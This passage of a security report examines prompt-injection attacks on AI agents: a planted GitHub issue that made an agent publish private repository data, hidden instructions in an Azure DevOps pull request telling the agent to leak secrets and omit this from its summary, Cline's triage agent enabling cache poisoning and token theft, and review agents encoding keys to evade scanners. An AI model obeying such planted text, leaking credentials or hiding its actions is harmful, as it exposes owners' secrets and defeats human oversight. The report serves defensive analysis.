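MAP would not have protected the keys in the example. It puts a SELECT on `integration_tokens` in the same class as a SELECT on `support_tickets`, so an agent limited to reading can run both. Ma and colleagues deliberately leave control over which tables the agent can access to the database, which applies its own permissions to any statement MAP allows. If the server logs in as a superuser, the agent can still read every row. MAP is a good safeguard against damage, but owners still need narrow database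 permissions to keep secrets from the agent.

The design also assumes that the MCP server and the database run on the same machine, but many agents connect to a database elsewhere, such as an agent on a developer's laptop that uses a hosted database. MAP also controls only the processes that the owner has registered. If someone copies a password from a public repository and uses it from another computer, MAP won't limit their access.

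Classifying queries by their first keyword creates further problems. MAP treats an unfamiliar keyword as administration, so it would block a reporting server's query that began with WITH, a common opening for complex reads. A string that puts a harmless SELECT before a deletion, like the one that defeated the filter in the OSV entry, would apparently count as reading. MAP also lets through any message type it doesn't recognise. The researchers tested each database's basic query message, but Postgres uses different messages for prepared statements, the single-statement form that Datadog's fix uses. An owner who applied that fix might therefore let the agent's queries pass through MAP unchecked.

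### The case for broad access

Developers have reasons to give agents more authority. A Supabase engineer said in the discussion on frontpage that a large share of the server's users were building applications and asked the model to help design the database. This requires migrations, which Supabase's more restricted server cannot perform. Datadog Security Labs also observed that agents often need open-ended tools, whereas an ordinary application would never run arbitrary SQL supplied by a user.

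One commenter on frontpage suggested that a model should only choose from a list of approved queries and fill in their parameters. Another replied that this would eliminate prompt injection, but probably also 90 percent of what was new about using a model. The percentage was a guess, but the objection is reasonable, because people connect a model to a database partly to ask questions nobody planned for.

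Narrow roles also take work to maintain. Someone has to know which columns each task uses, and when a developer adds a column or a table, the agent can't read it until someone updates the grants. A person running a small company alone may find it much easier to paste in the administrator's connection string, which never produces a permission error.

But most of the servers that requested complete control in the study by Ma and colleagues had no code for migrations. A developer can usually separate migrations from work on real customers' data, because designing a table requires permission to change the database's structure but not access to real support tickets. Neon advises users of its own server to connect it to a development copy, much as Supabase did in 2025. An agent that answers questions about live tickets needs the real rows, but it doesn't need to alter the tables. The developer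 can use a different connection for each job, and creating the narrow role in the example took only three SQL commands.

Owners can find out which permissions an agent needs by running it on a copy of the database and recording its queries. They can then give the live role access to the columns the agent used. MAP has a similar audit mode for its three classes, which records queries above the ceiling without blocking them.

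Narrow limits are harder to set when a developer is investigating a fault in a live system and doesn't yet know which tables matter. The developer may need to read widely for an hour or so. A temporary role can allow this and then expire, and the developer can disconnect the agent's browser and email while the role is active. Storing keys outside the database also helps, because the agent's role can't read them there. GitHub has taken this approach further in its newer agent workflows.

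## The public issue that reached private repositories

A single GitHub token can give access to many repositories, which often have different readers. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed how a stranger could exploit this. They planted an issue in a public repository, and an agent using GitHub's official MCP server responded by publishing information from the owner's private repositories. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration.

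### From the issue to the pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an account with one public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The attacker planted an issue that looked like a friendly suggestion. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker praised the project, said its author deserved more recognition, and asked for a chapter about the author in the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors, drawing on all the author's repositories. The attacker also asked for a list of those repositories and claimed that the author didn't care about privacy.

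The owner was using Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, with Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month. The owner only asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent went through them, came to the planted one, read data from the private repositories, and put that data into a pull request on the Pacman repository. A pull request is a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject, but on a public repository anyone can read it as soon as it exists, so rejecting it would not have kept the information private.

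The pull request revealed information about the private repositories, including one named Jupiter Star. It also revealed the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs didn't report that any token or key leaked.

### Why the researchers blamed the architecture

The researchers announced a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server, but they explained that the server's code had no flaw. It listed the issues, read private files with a token that allowed this, and opened a pull request that the owner was entitled to open. Nobody had tampered with the server's tools either. The problem came from giving all these abilities to a model that also read strangers' text, so the researchers expected it to affect any agent that used the server, whatever its model. They concluded that GitHub could not solve it alone by patching the server.

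GitHub normally protects private repositories by checking who is making a request, so it refuses a stranger who requests a file from Jupiter Star. The owner's token passes this check for every repository, so once the agent had it, only the model's judgement kept the private files off a public page. The server alone supplied all three conditions for a leak.

### Tokens for a single repository

One could blame this leak on the owner's choice of token. A fine-grained token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented it, because GitHub would have refused the agent's requests for private files.

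That is technically correct, and Invariant also recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need. The researchers add that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. They had a commercial reason to say so, because Invariant sold a more flexible control called Guardrails.

The stronger reply is that a token for the whole account saves work. A developer who moves between several repositories in a day would otherwise have to keep changing narrow tokens or run a separate copy of the server for each one. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) was still adapting its server to the older classic tokens. When the server starts with one, it now checks which kinds of action the token permits and hides from the model any tools that need others. The token still covers the same repositories.

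An agent can also receive a broad token that the developer created for something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run sessions on remote machines. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a setup command that copies the token from GitHub's command-line program on the developer's computer. The developer can then start a session on any repository the token covers. Alternatively, the developer can install a GitHub app on selected private repositories, which requires deciding which ones the agent needs.

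*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people tended to give agents more access than necessary. The finding is about permissions in general, so it doesn't show how many GitHub tokens are too broad, but it is a good reason not to rely on every developer choosing a narrow token.

### One repository per session

Invariant proposed letting the developer keep a broad token but restricting each session to one repository. A program between the agent and the server would compare the repository and owner named in each call. If *a* is an earlier call in the session and *b* a later one, the rule is:

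Block *b* if repository(*a*) ≠ repository(*b*) or owner(*a*) ≠ owner(*b*)

In the demonstration, the agent's first call named the Pacman repository, so the program would have blocked a later attempt to read Jupiter Star. The developer could still work on Jupiter Star in a new session, where the agent would not have read the planted issue.

This restriction is inconvenient when a task involves two repositories, such as fixing a fault in a public library that only shows up in a private application. The developer would need two sessions and have to copy the relevant details from one to the other. That is slower, but it lets a person decide which details become public.

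The rule also has to cover every route to GitHub. A tool that searches all of an account's repositories might not name a specific one, so it has to be handled separately. An agent that can run shell commands and read the token could bypass the program that applies the rule and contact GitHub itself.

The check itself can also contain a bug. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an example in Anthropic's MCP server for git, the program developers use to track code changes. Users could restrict this server to one repository, but versions before a December 2025 release didn't check file paths properly, so a specially written path could let the agent reach a different repository or another part of the computer. This was an ordinary programming error that Anthropic could fix, unlike the weakness Invariant demonstrated.

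Claude Code's remote sessions use a stronger version of Invariant's idea. When Anthropic hosts the session, the GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent works. A separate program adds it to outgoing requests and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. The agent therefore can't get around the restriction by finding the credential. But if a user attaches a public and a private repository to the same session, the agent can again move text between them.

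### What approval prompts show, and who reads them

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking every action carefully. The early calls might have looked harmless because the agent was reading the owner's files. But the call that wrote the salary into a public repository had to contain the salary, so a user who read all of it could have noticed the leak.

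Many prompts are harder to judge because they show the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a Python setup script. The command is short and familiar, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap.

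People choose "always allow" largely because there are so many prompts, sometimes hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Its participants also found that agents did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. This is a particular risk with "always allow", because a user who approves several sensible pull requests and then allows all of them has also allowed one that publishes their salary.

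Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably safe. But 62 percent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

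Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also making a case for its auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. That model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But the testers did worse as sessions went on, which is good evidence of fatigue. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline, since they were equally low at the start.

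Users paid more attention to less routine questions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39 percent of the time. This suggests that a prompt would work better if it appeared only for unusual events, such as data moving from a private repository to a public one. Before allowing a pull request, auto mode now checks whether its destination is public, private or trusted. This check is directly relevant to Invariant's attack, but even after Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7 percent of a set of artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses.

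### GitHub's later measures

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the calls agents make through its hosted MCP server. If a call involving a public repository contains a secret, such as a token or key, the server blocks the call by default, though users can often choose to proceed. According to GitHub's documentation, the protection now also covers private repositories with GitHub's Advanced Security service.

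The scan would not have stopped Invariant's leak, because a salary, a plan to move abroad and the name of a repository are private but aren't credentials. GitHub acknowledged in its announcement that the scan won't stop leaks of non-secret data. The scan would have been more useful if the issue had contained a request for a key stored in Jupiter Star.

GitHub (2025) added two more defences in December. The first, which is on by default, removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. The text in Invariant's issue was visible, so this defence would not have stopped the attack.

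The second, Lockdown mode, is off until the user enables it. In public repositories, it withholds text by anyone without push access (permission to change the repository's code), so a stranger's issue should never reach the model. DevClass called an earlier proposal for a similar filter crude because it would also remove many useful contributions. An owner can't use Lockdown mode with an agent meant to sort bug reports from the public.

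Lockdown mode would have stopped the leak if it applied to the tool the agent used. The December announcement named tools that read a single issue or its comments, but it didn't name the tool for listing a repository's issues, which Invariant's agent used to find the planted text. GitHub's documentation describes the mode more broadly, as filtering all issues, pull requests, comments and discussions from people without push access.

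Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a small test from August 2026. With lockdown mode off, the server returned an outsider's issue in full, and with it on, the server returned an error. But the server also refused to return an issue by someone who probably did have push access. The tester didn't belong to the repository, and their token couldn't look up other people's permissions there. The mode therefore seems to suit people who maintain a repository, like the owner in Invariant's demonstration, better than people who only read one.

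The filter has also had bugs. Aikido, a security company, lists a fault in versions up to 1.0.2 that could let outsiders' text through. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes how a server shared by several people could reuse one person's view of a repository to decide what another person's agent could safely read.

GitHub's server also has a read-only mode. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) explains that this mode disables every tool that makes changes, even tools enabled by another setting. It would have stopped the leak by preventing the agent from creating the pull request. As with read-only database access, though, the agent could still have read the private data.

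Invariant was therefore a little too pessimistic about changes to the server. GitHub added an option that can block this kind of attack, but it also hides the public's reports from the agent.

### The same weakness in Azure DevOps

In July 2026, almost fourteen months after Invariant's demonstration, the security company Manifold Security showed a similar attack on Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps. Companies use Azure DevOps to store code and documents and to run jobs that release software. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, describes how Manifold's Francisco Rosales hid instructions in an HTML comment in the description of a pull request. The website doesn't display the comment, but the server passes it to the agent.

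The instructions told the agent to approve the pull request, run a release job in another project, and copy a page of production secrets into a comment on the pull request. They also told it to leave all this out of its summary. When a reviewer asked for a routine review, the agent followed these instructions. Manifold confirmed the attack with Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

The attacker needed permission to contribute to one project, whereas almost anyone can file an issue on a public GitHub repository. But the agent had the reviewer's credentials, which also worked on projects the attacker couldn't access. Here the private information included secrets that might give access to other systems.

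Microsoft had already added a defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. It applied spotlighting to wiki pages and the output of automated jobs, but not to pull request descriptions. The attack therefore reveals a gap in coverage, but it doesn't test how well spotlighting works where Microsoft applied it.

When *Invisible Ink* appeared, Microsoft had acknowledged Manifold's report but had not released a fix. Two weeks later, Microsoft announced the full release of the hosted server in *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), without mentioning the flaw or a fix.

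One demonstration can't establish how common such leaks are, but it shows that an official server from a major company was still open to this kind of attack in mid-2026. The article recommends limiting the agent's token to the project under review and removing its tools for running release jobs and reading wikis. These limits matter more when a team runs its review agent automatically on every new pull request, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to ask for a review.

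## The issue title that led to Cline's release tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use inside editors such as VS Code or from the command line. In December 2025 its maintainers set up another agent to sort the bug reports in Cline's GitHub repository, and it ran whenever anyone opened an issue. On 17 February 2026, an unknown person used one of Cline's publishing tokens to release an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. This was real misuse, unlike the Supabase and GitHub demonstrations, but the evidence that the token leaked through the issue-sorting agent is circumstantial.

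### An agent that answered every new issue

Sorting new issues, or triage, takes up a lot of maintainers' time. Cline's workflow started Claude Code on a runner to write a first response to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the maintainers had let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and had let the agent run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem within days. He writes in *Clinejection* that the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, among the maintainers' instructions. Models learn in training to treat tool results with some suspicion, but this model received the title as part of its assignment rather than as a tool result.

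Khan tested the workflow on a copy of the repository, using an issue title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper package before continuing triage. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, followed the instruction in every attempt. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline but could lead to code in an attacker's copy of the project. The agent installed the package with npm, the standard program for installing JavaScript packages. During installation, npm can run a script supplied by the package's author, so the attacker's code could run before the model could inspect it.

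### From the triage job to the nightly build

An attacker who got this far would have had little to steal. The job's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change code. The only other secret was a key for Anthropic's models, which the attacker could use at Cline's expense. Cline kept its publishing tokens in other workflows, including one that released an experimental build every night.

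The triage job and the nightly job shared a build cache, which stores files from one job so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. Each entry has a key that later jobs use to find it. Cline's nightly job computed its keys from the operating system and a public file listing package versions, so an outsider could compute them too.

On GitHub, all workflows that ran on a repository's default branch, the main line of its code, could read and write the same cache, even if their own instructions never mentioned caching. An attacker with code running in the triage job could therefore poison the cache by saving altered files under the key that the nightly job would look for. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would restore those files and run the code hidden in them, which could send the publishing tokens to the attacker.

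GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job's token couldn't delete one. But when a repository's cache exceeds its storage limit, GitHub removes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the legitimate entries, then replace them. Until November 2025, GitHub removed entries once a day. It then began removing them immediately, so an attacker could complete the replacement during a single job. Khan had published a tool that automated the technique and had used it in reports to other projects.

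In Khan's account, an attacker could write to the cache from the triage workflow even if that workflow didn't use the cache itself. Willison (2026) writes that Cline's two workflows used the same cache key, which would suggest that the maintainers could have solved the problem by renaming the key in one of them, but neither Khan nor Cline describes the problem that way.

On the copy, Khan tested only the first stage, in which the agent ran the planted command. Khan worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and from experience with the cache technique elsewhere. Cline describes the same path in its post-mortem and doesn't dispute any part of it.

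### Why a nightly token could publish a production release

Cline built its nightly versions and its production releases in separate workflows, and only the nightly workflow restored files from the cache. This separation would have limited the damage, but the nightly tokens also worked for production releases.

Cline's tokens for nightly releases could also publish production releases because of how the registries assign permissions. Cline distributed its editor extension through Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, an alternative used by other editors. Both tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same identity. The npm registry, which distributes the command-line tool, can tie a token to a particular package. But Cline released the nightly and production versions of that tool as one package, so a token limited to that package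 still covered both.

Cline told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval, which it thought had reduced the exposure. Such approval controls who can run a release workflow, but a thief with the token can skip the workflow and publish directly to the registry. GitHub describes attackers stealing secrets to publish malicious packages from their own machines.

### The token that stayed active

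Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan sent three more messages, the last on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began rotating its credentials (replacing them and cancelling the old ones). Cline later told Khan that its slow response had been unacceptable.

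On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have Cline npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked. Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline answered the next day that it had revoked every publishing token and found no unauthorised releases.

During the rotation, someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked the result on npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

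At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a Cline release token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that a monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Cline then revoked the right token.

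Grafana Labs, a larger company that makes monitoring software, made a similar mistake three months later. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how malicious code from a poisoned software package ran on the company's build machines on 11 May and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs believed it had rotated all of them, but it had missed one. An intruder used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories, including private ones, and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company doesn't report that an AI agent was involved.

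After rotating a credential, Cline now tests the credential itself, for example by checking that the old token no longer works. That would have exposed its mistake in February. It wouldn't have helped Grafana Labs, which didn't know that the remaining credential needed replacing. Before a company can test its credentials, it has to know which ones a compromised job could read, and it is much easier to list them before an attack.

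### What the unauthorised version installed

Cline compared 2.3.0 with the previous release and found the program itself identical. The publisher had added one instruction to the package's settings that made npm also install OpenClaw, which people installing the Cline update hadn't asked for. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can have wide access to files and commands.

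Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, reports 418,545 for the month ending that day, an average of about 4,700 every eight hours. Likhith's count is therefore roughly what normal traffic would produce. The count doesn't show how many people received OpenClaw, because automated build systems also download packages.

Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Plate agrees, comparing the release to a prank and telling users they don't need to replace their own credentials. Likhith was more worried because OpenClaw can read stored keys, run commands and stay active as a background service that survives a restart. Plate found that the release neither installed nor started this service, so the lower estimate fits this release better, though Likhith's warning fairly describes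 what OpenClaw can do once it is running.

The security researcher Michael Bargury objected to the low rating, calling the breach "as high as it gets" in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). The advisory's rating reflected the harm done by one added instruction, whereas Bargury considered what the stolen access allowed. The outcome for users depended largely on what the thief chose to do, since the same token would have let the thief publish a version that collected every user's passwords and keys. The nightly jobs also held the tokens for the editor extension, which Cline said had passed five million installs and which many users update automatically. Cline replaced those tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

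### What connects the issue to the release

Cline has confirmed that the publisher of 2.3.0 used the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. How that person got the token is less certain. Khan wrote that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". The entry also quotes an update in which Khan denies any overt testing on Cline's real repository.

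Someone else did test it there. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, opened from an account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own. The issue's title closely resembled those Khan had used and contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from the account's copy of Cline. About five minutes later, the account's user closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

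Khan's test repository had been public, with planted titles visible from 2 January, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied them. The attacker tried the method twelve days before Khan's article appeared, so the article can't have given them the idea. But the test repository may have, and keeping it private would have avoided that risk.

Two later events fit the same explanation. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of the cache-poisoning tool. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer correctly reported that an npm token still worked, although Cline believed it had revoked them all. This suggests that the emailer had the token.

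The reports by Khan, Cline and Bargury don't include a log of the triage agent carrying out the January instruction or of a nightly job sending out the token. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the cache and reports that a third party used the token, but it doesn't state that an attack on the cache led to the token's use. None of the three reports identifies the owner of the January account as the sender of the email or the publisher of 2.3.0.

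Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI tool, nevertheless attributes the whole attack to that account with high confidence. Bargury also dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue appeared. That is too early if the attacker used the route Khan described, which required waiting for the next nightly job. The simplest explanation is still that one person carried out the whole attack. But other people could have found Khan's test repository, and anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited the flaw during the seven weeks it was open.

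Likhith found that version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary npm account belonging to Cline, outside the automated pipeline. So whoever published it had the key itself and could use it days after Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow. The registry's records don't support the claim, in a blog post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), that the attacker got the malicious package into Cline's nightly workflow and had it published as an official update.

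### What the triage job's permissions left out

Cline had followed part of the standard advice on least privilege by restricting the triage job's GitHub token, so GitHub would have refused any attempt to change Cline's code with it. But those restrictions didn't apply to the cache. GitHub gave each job a separate cache token, and according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), that token allowed both reading and writing, regardless of which event started the job. A maintainer reviewing the triage workflow would have seen modest permissions and no mention of a cache.

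To find this weakness, the maintainer would have had to list everything the nightly release job read before publishing and check who could write to each item. The release job read the cache, which the triage job could write to, and any stranger could direct the triage job. In its post-mortem, Cline compares the arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

Attackers can use the route through the cache without an agent. On 11 May 2026 they used it against TanStack, a collection of widely used JavaScript packages, after entering through a workflow that handled outside contributions unsafely. InfoQ (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. This was the attack that reached Grafana Labs. In Cline's case the agent made the first step easier, because an attacker only had to write a persuasive sentence in an issue title.

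In June GitHub began giving jobs a read-only token for the default branch's cache by default if they run in that branch's context and someone other than a collaborator can trigger them. A workflow that starts when a stranger opens an issue appears to meet both conditions, so a triage job like Cline's could no longer poison the nightly build through the cache. It could still restore files that trusted jobs had saved. GitHub has also added a cache-mode setting that lets developers limit cache access for a single workflow or job. These changes cover only the cache, and a build machine that keeps files between jobs could give attackers a similar route.

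### Closing the route

Khan recommended removing the triage agent's ability to run general shell commands and to write or edit files. The agent could still have read the code and used the few GitHub commands it needed, but the planted title would have failed at the first step. Cline removed its AI triage workflows altogether and said any future automation would be read-only and have no shell. An agent without a shell can't run the program to check whether a reported bug is real. These restrictions are also not a complete defence, because agents in other projects' workflows have leaked keys through the comments they post.

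Attackers are still looking for such agents. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for instructions that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents in issues and pull requests, more than half of them aimed at a project's own triage, review or automation agents. One attack, from July 2026, tried to make the agent that looks for duplicate issues in Google's Gemini CLI project copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step might reveal it. The study doesn't establish that any of the attacks succeeded. It also covers only hidden text, which excludes attacks like the visible title in the Cline case, so the true number of attempts is probably higher.

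Khan's second recommendation was that jobs with publishing secrets should never restore files from a cache. Cline adopted this on 9 February. Its releases now take a little longer to build, but this matters little because the job runs at most a few times a day.

Khan also advised Cline to publish nightly builds under a separate identity, with a different package name on npm and a different publisher on the two extension marketplaces. A thief with the nightly tokens could then have attacked only people who had chosen to install experimental builds. Cline's post-mortem doesn't list this among its changes.

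The remaining remedy is to stop storing publishing tokens and use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm the identity of a program or person to another. A maintainer first tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement identifying the repository and workflow. npm checks the signature, compares the details with the maintainer's settings, and issues a short-lived credential. The maintainer then has no permanent token to keep in a workflow or overlook during a rotation.

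npm calls this trusted publishing. It can also attach an attestation, a signed record linking a version to the source code and the workflow run that produced it. Version 2.3.0 had no attestation, which is one reason StepSecurity's system noticed it so quickly.

Cline had set up trusted publishing before the attack. But Plate concluded from the registry's records that Cline hadn't turned off publishing with ordinary tokens, so the old token still worked. Since the incident, Cline has published to npm only through OIDC.

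The TanStack attackers got past this protection by running their code inside the project's own release pipeline, where they could obtain valid OIDC credentials and publish at once. Someone who had poisoned Cline's cache could have tried the same during a nightly job. OIDC alone would have prevented the release of 17 February, because a credential stolen before Cline removed the triage workflow on 9 February would have expired long before then. To prevent a malicious release from inside the nightly job, Cline also had to stop that job from using files that strangers could alter.

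## The review agents that posted their own keys

Anthropic, Google and GitHub offer agents that a project can add to its repository to review code or work on issues. Anthropic's and Google's are actions, packaged steps that a workflow can call. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, reported that planted text could make an agent from each company publish its own credentials on GitHub. These were demonstrations, but someone had already tried a similar attack on Cline's triage agent in January.

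### The pattern Aikido found in December

Aikido had described the same weakness four months earlier and named it PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* tested the workflow that sorted issues for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The workflow stored each issue's title and body in environment variables, a standard protection against command injection that keeps the shell from running the text as code. But the workflow then copied the text into the model's prompt, where the protection has no effect.

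The agent could run only four shell commands, which let it print text and view, edit and comment on issues, but these were enough to leak credentials. Daelman's test issue described a broken login button, followed by what looked like extra project instructions to put two credentials into the issue's text. The agent did so, revealing the job's GitHub token and a key for Google's models. It could have leaked a Google Cloud token in the same way. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

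Aikido found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows. Aikido also sells a scanner that looks for the problem.

### Three agents and three ways out

Guan calls the attack "Comment and Control" in an account that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. The name is a pun on command and control, the term for the servers that attackers use to direct hacked computers and collect stolen data. In this attack, GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys, so the attacker didn't need a server.

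| Agent | Where the attacker planted text | What leaked | Where it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | A key for Anthropic's models and the job's GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title of an issue and comments under it | A key for Google's models | A public comment on the issue |
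| Copilot agent (GitHub) | A hidden comment in the body of an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens and a Copilot token | A file committed in a pull request |

Anthropic's action checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title directly into the agent's prompt, as Cline's workflow had done with issue titles, and put no limits on the agent's tools. Guan wrote a title telling the agent to run commands that listed the environment variables of running programs. The agent included the results in its review, and the action posted them as a "security finding". The same values appeared in the job's log, which few people read. An attacker who collected them from the log could leave the pull request's conversation looking normal.

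Google's action appended an issue's comments to the agent's starting prompt. The researchers planted an instruction in the issue's title and followed it with increasingly forceful comments until the agent replied with the full key.

GitHub's Copilot agent had better defenses. When a developer assigns it an issue, it writes the code and opens a pull request. The researchers wrote an issue containing a harmless debugging request and put further instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub's website doesn't display. The developer who assigned the issue would have had no reason to suspect it.

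GitHub had also added three protections around the model, and all of them failed. It removed sensitive variables from the shell that ran the agent's commands, but the main program and an MCP server on the same machine still had them, and the shell could inspect both. It scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a token, but the agent followed a planted instruction to encode the output first, so the scanner's patterns no longer matched. A firewall restricted outgoing traffic to approved sites, but GitHub was one of them because the agent has to upload its work there.

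### The key that pays for the model

The three agents worked on machines where environment variables held their credentials. An action's program has to send a key with every request to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's review action started Claude with all of the job's variables, and the commands that Claude ran could read them. A maintainer can remove every other secret from such a job, but with this design the agent stops working without the model key, so even an agent that only labels issues holds a key worth stealing.

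The agents could also post text where outsiders could read it. Removing this ability from a review agent is hard because its job is to post comments.

Anthropic later tried to keep the key away from the agent's commands, much as GitHub had. In jobs that outsiders could start, Claude Code's general GitHub action removed secrets from the shell's environment. Microsoft (2026) found that this didn't cover the file-reading tool, which ran inside Claude Code's own process and could open a system file listing that process's environment variables. In Microsoft's laboratory test, the planted text described the task as a compliance review and had the model remove the recognisable beginning of the key. This got past both the model's tendency to refuse such requests and GitHub's scanner. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May. But the key stayed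 in the process, so the fix works only as long as no other tool can read it there.

Microsoft had begun this research after finding instructions that attackers had planted in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One issue, disguised as a request for diagnostics, led an agent to add hidden code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had accepted and published the change, the code would have stolen visitors' session tokens, which keep people logged in to a website. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked.

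### When an outsider's job receives secrets

These attacks are possible only if the job that reads the stranger's text also has access to secrets, which depends on what started the job. Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. If the workflow uses the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub withholds the project's secrets from these jobs by default, because they may run code the outsider has altered. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the workflow from the project's own branch and lets it use the secrets. VentureBeat made this distinction in its report on the April findings, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Issues and comments also start the project's own version of a workflow, so those jobs can use secrets too.

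The safer trigger doesn't suit a review agent. Without secrets, the job has no model key, so the agent can't review the contributions that most need checking. A maintainer who wants those reviews has a reason to switch to `pull_request_target`, which puts the key on the machine that processes the outsider's title. Guan's attack on Anthropic's review action threatens projects that have made this switch, but not those that use the ordinary trigger and take outside changes only from forks. Guan says exposed repositories exist but doesn't estimate how many.

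Google's action was easier to reach than Copilot in projects that ran it on every new issue, because Copilot needed someone on the project to assign it the issue. GitHub's rules for forks made no difference there, because the agent already had its tokens.

Some actions also check who started the job. By default, Claude Code's general action and OpenAI's Codex action run only for people with write permission, but each has a setting that lets anyone run it. In Daelman's tests, an attacker who could start a Claude workflow that used that setting could almost always get a powerful GitHub token. A Codex workflow became vulnerable only if its owner had also weakened a second setting.

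### The check that trusted every app

The default check in Claude Code's action also let through any GitHub App (a program that acts on GitHub under its own account), apparently on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository where nobody has installed it. A stranger could therefore start jobs meant only for trusted users. Workflows that ran when someone mentioned Claude also checked that the user was human, but workflows in which the maintainer supplied the prompt did not.

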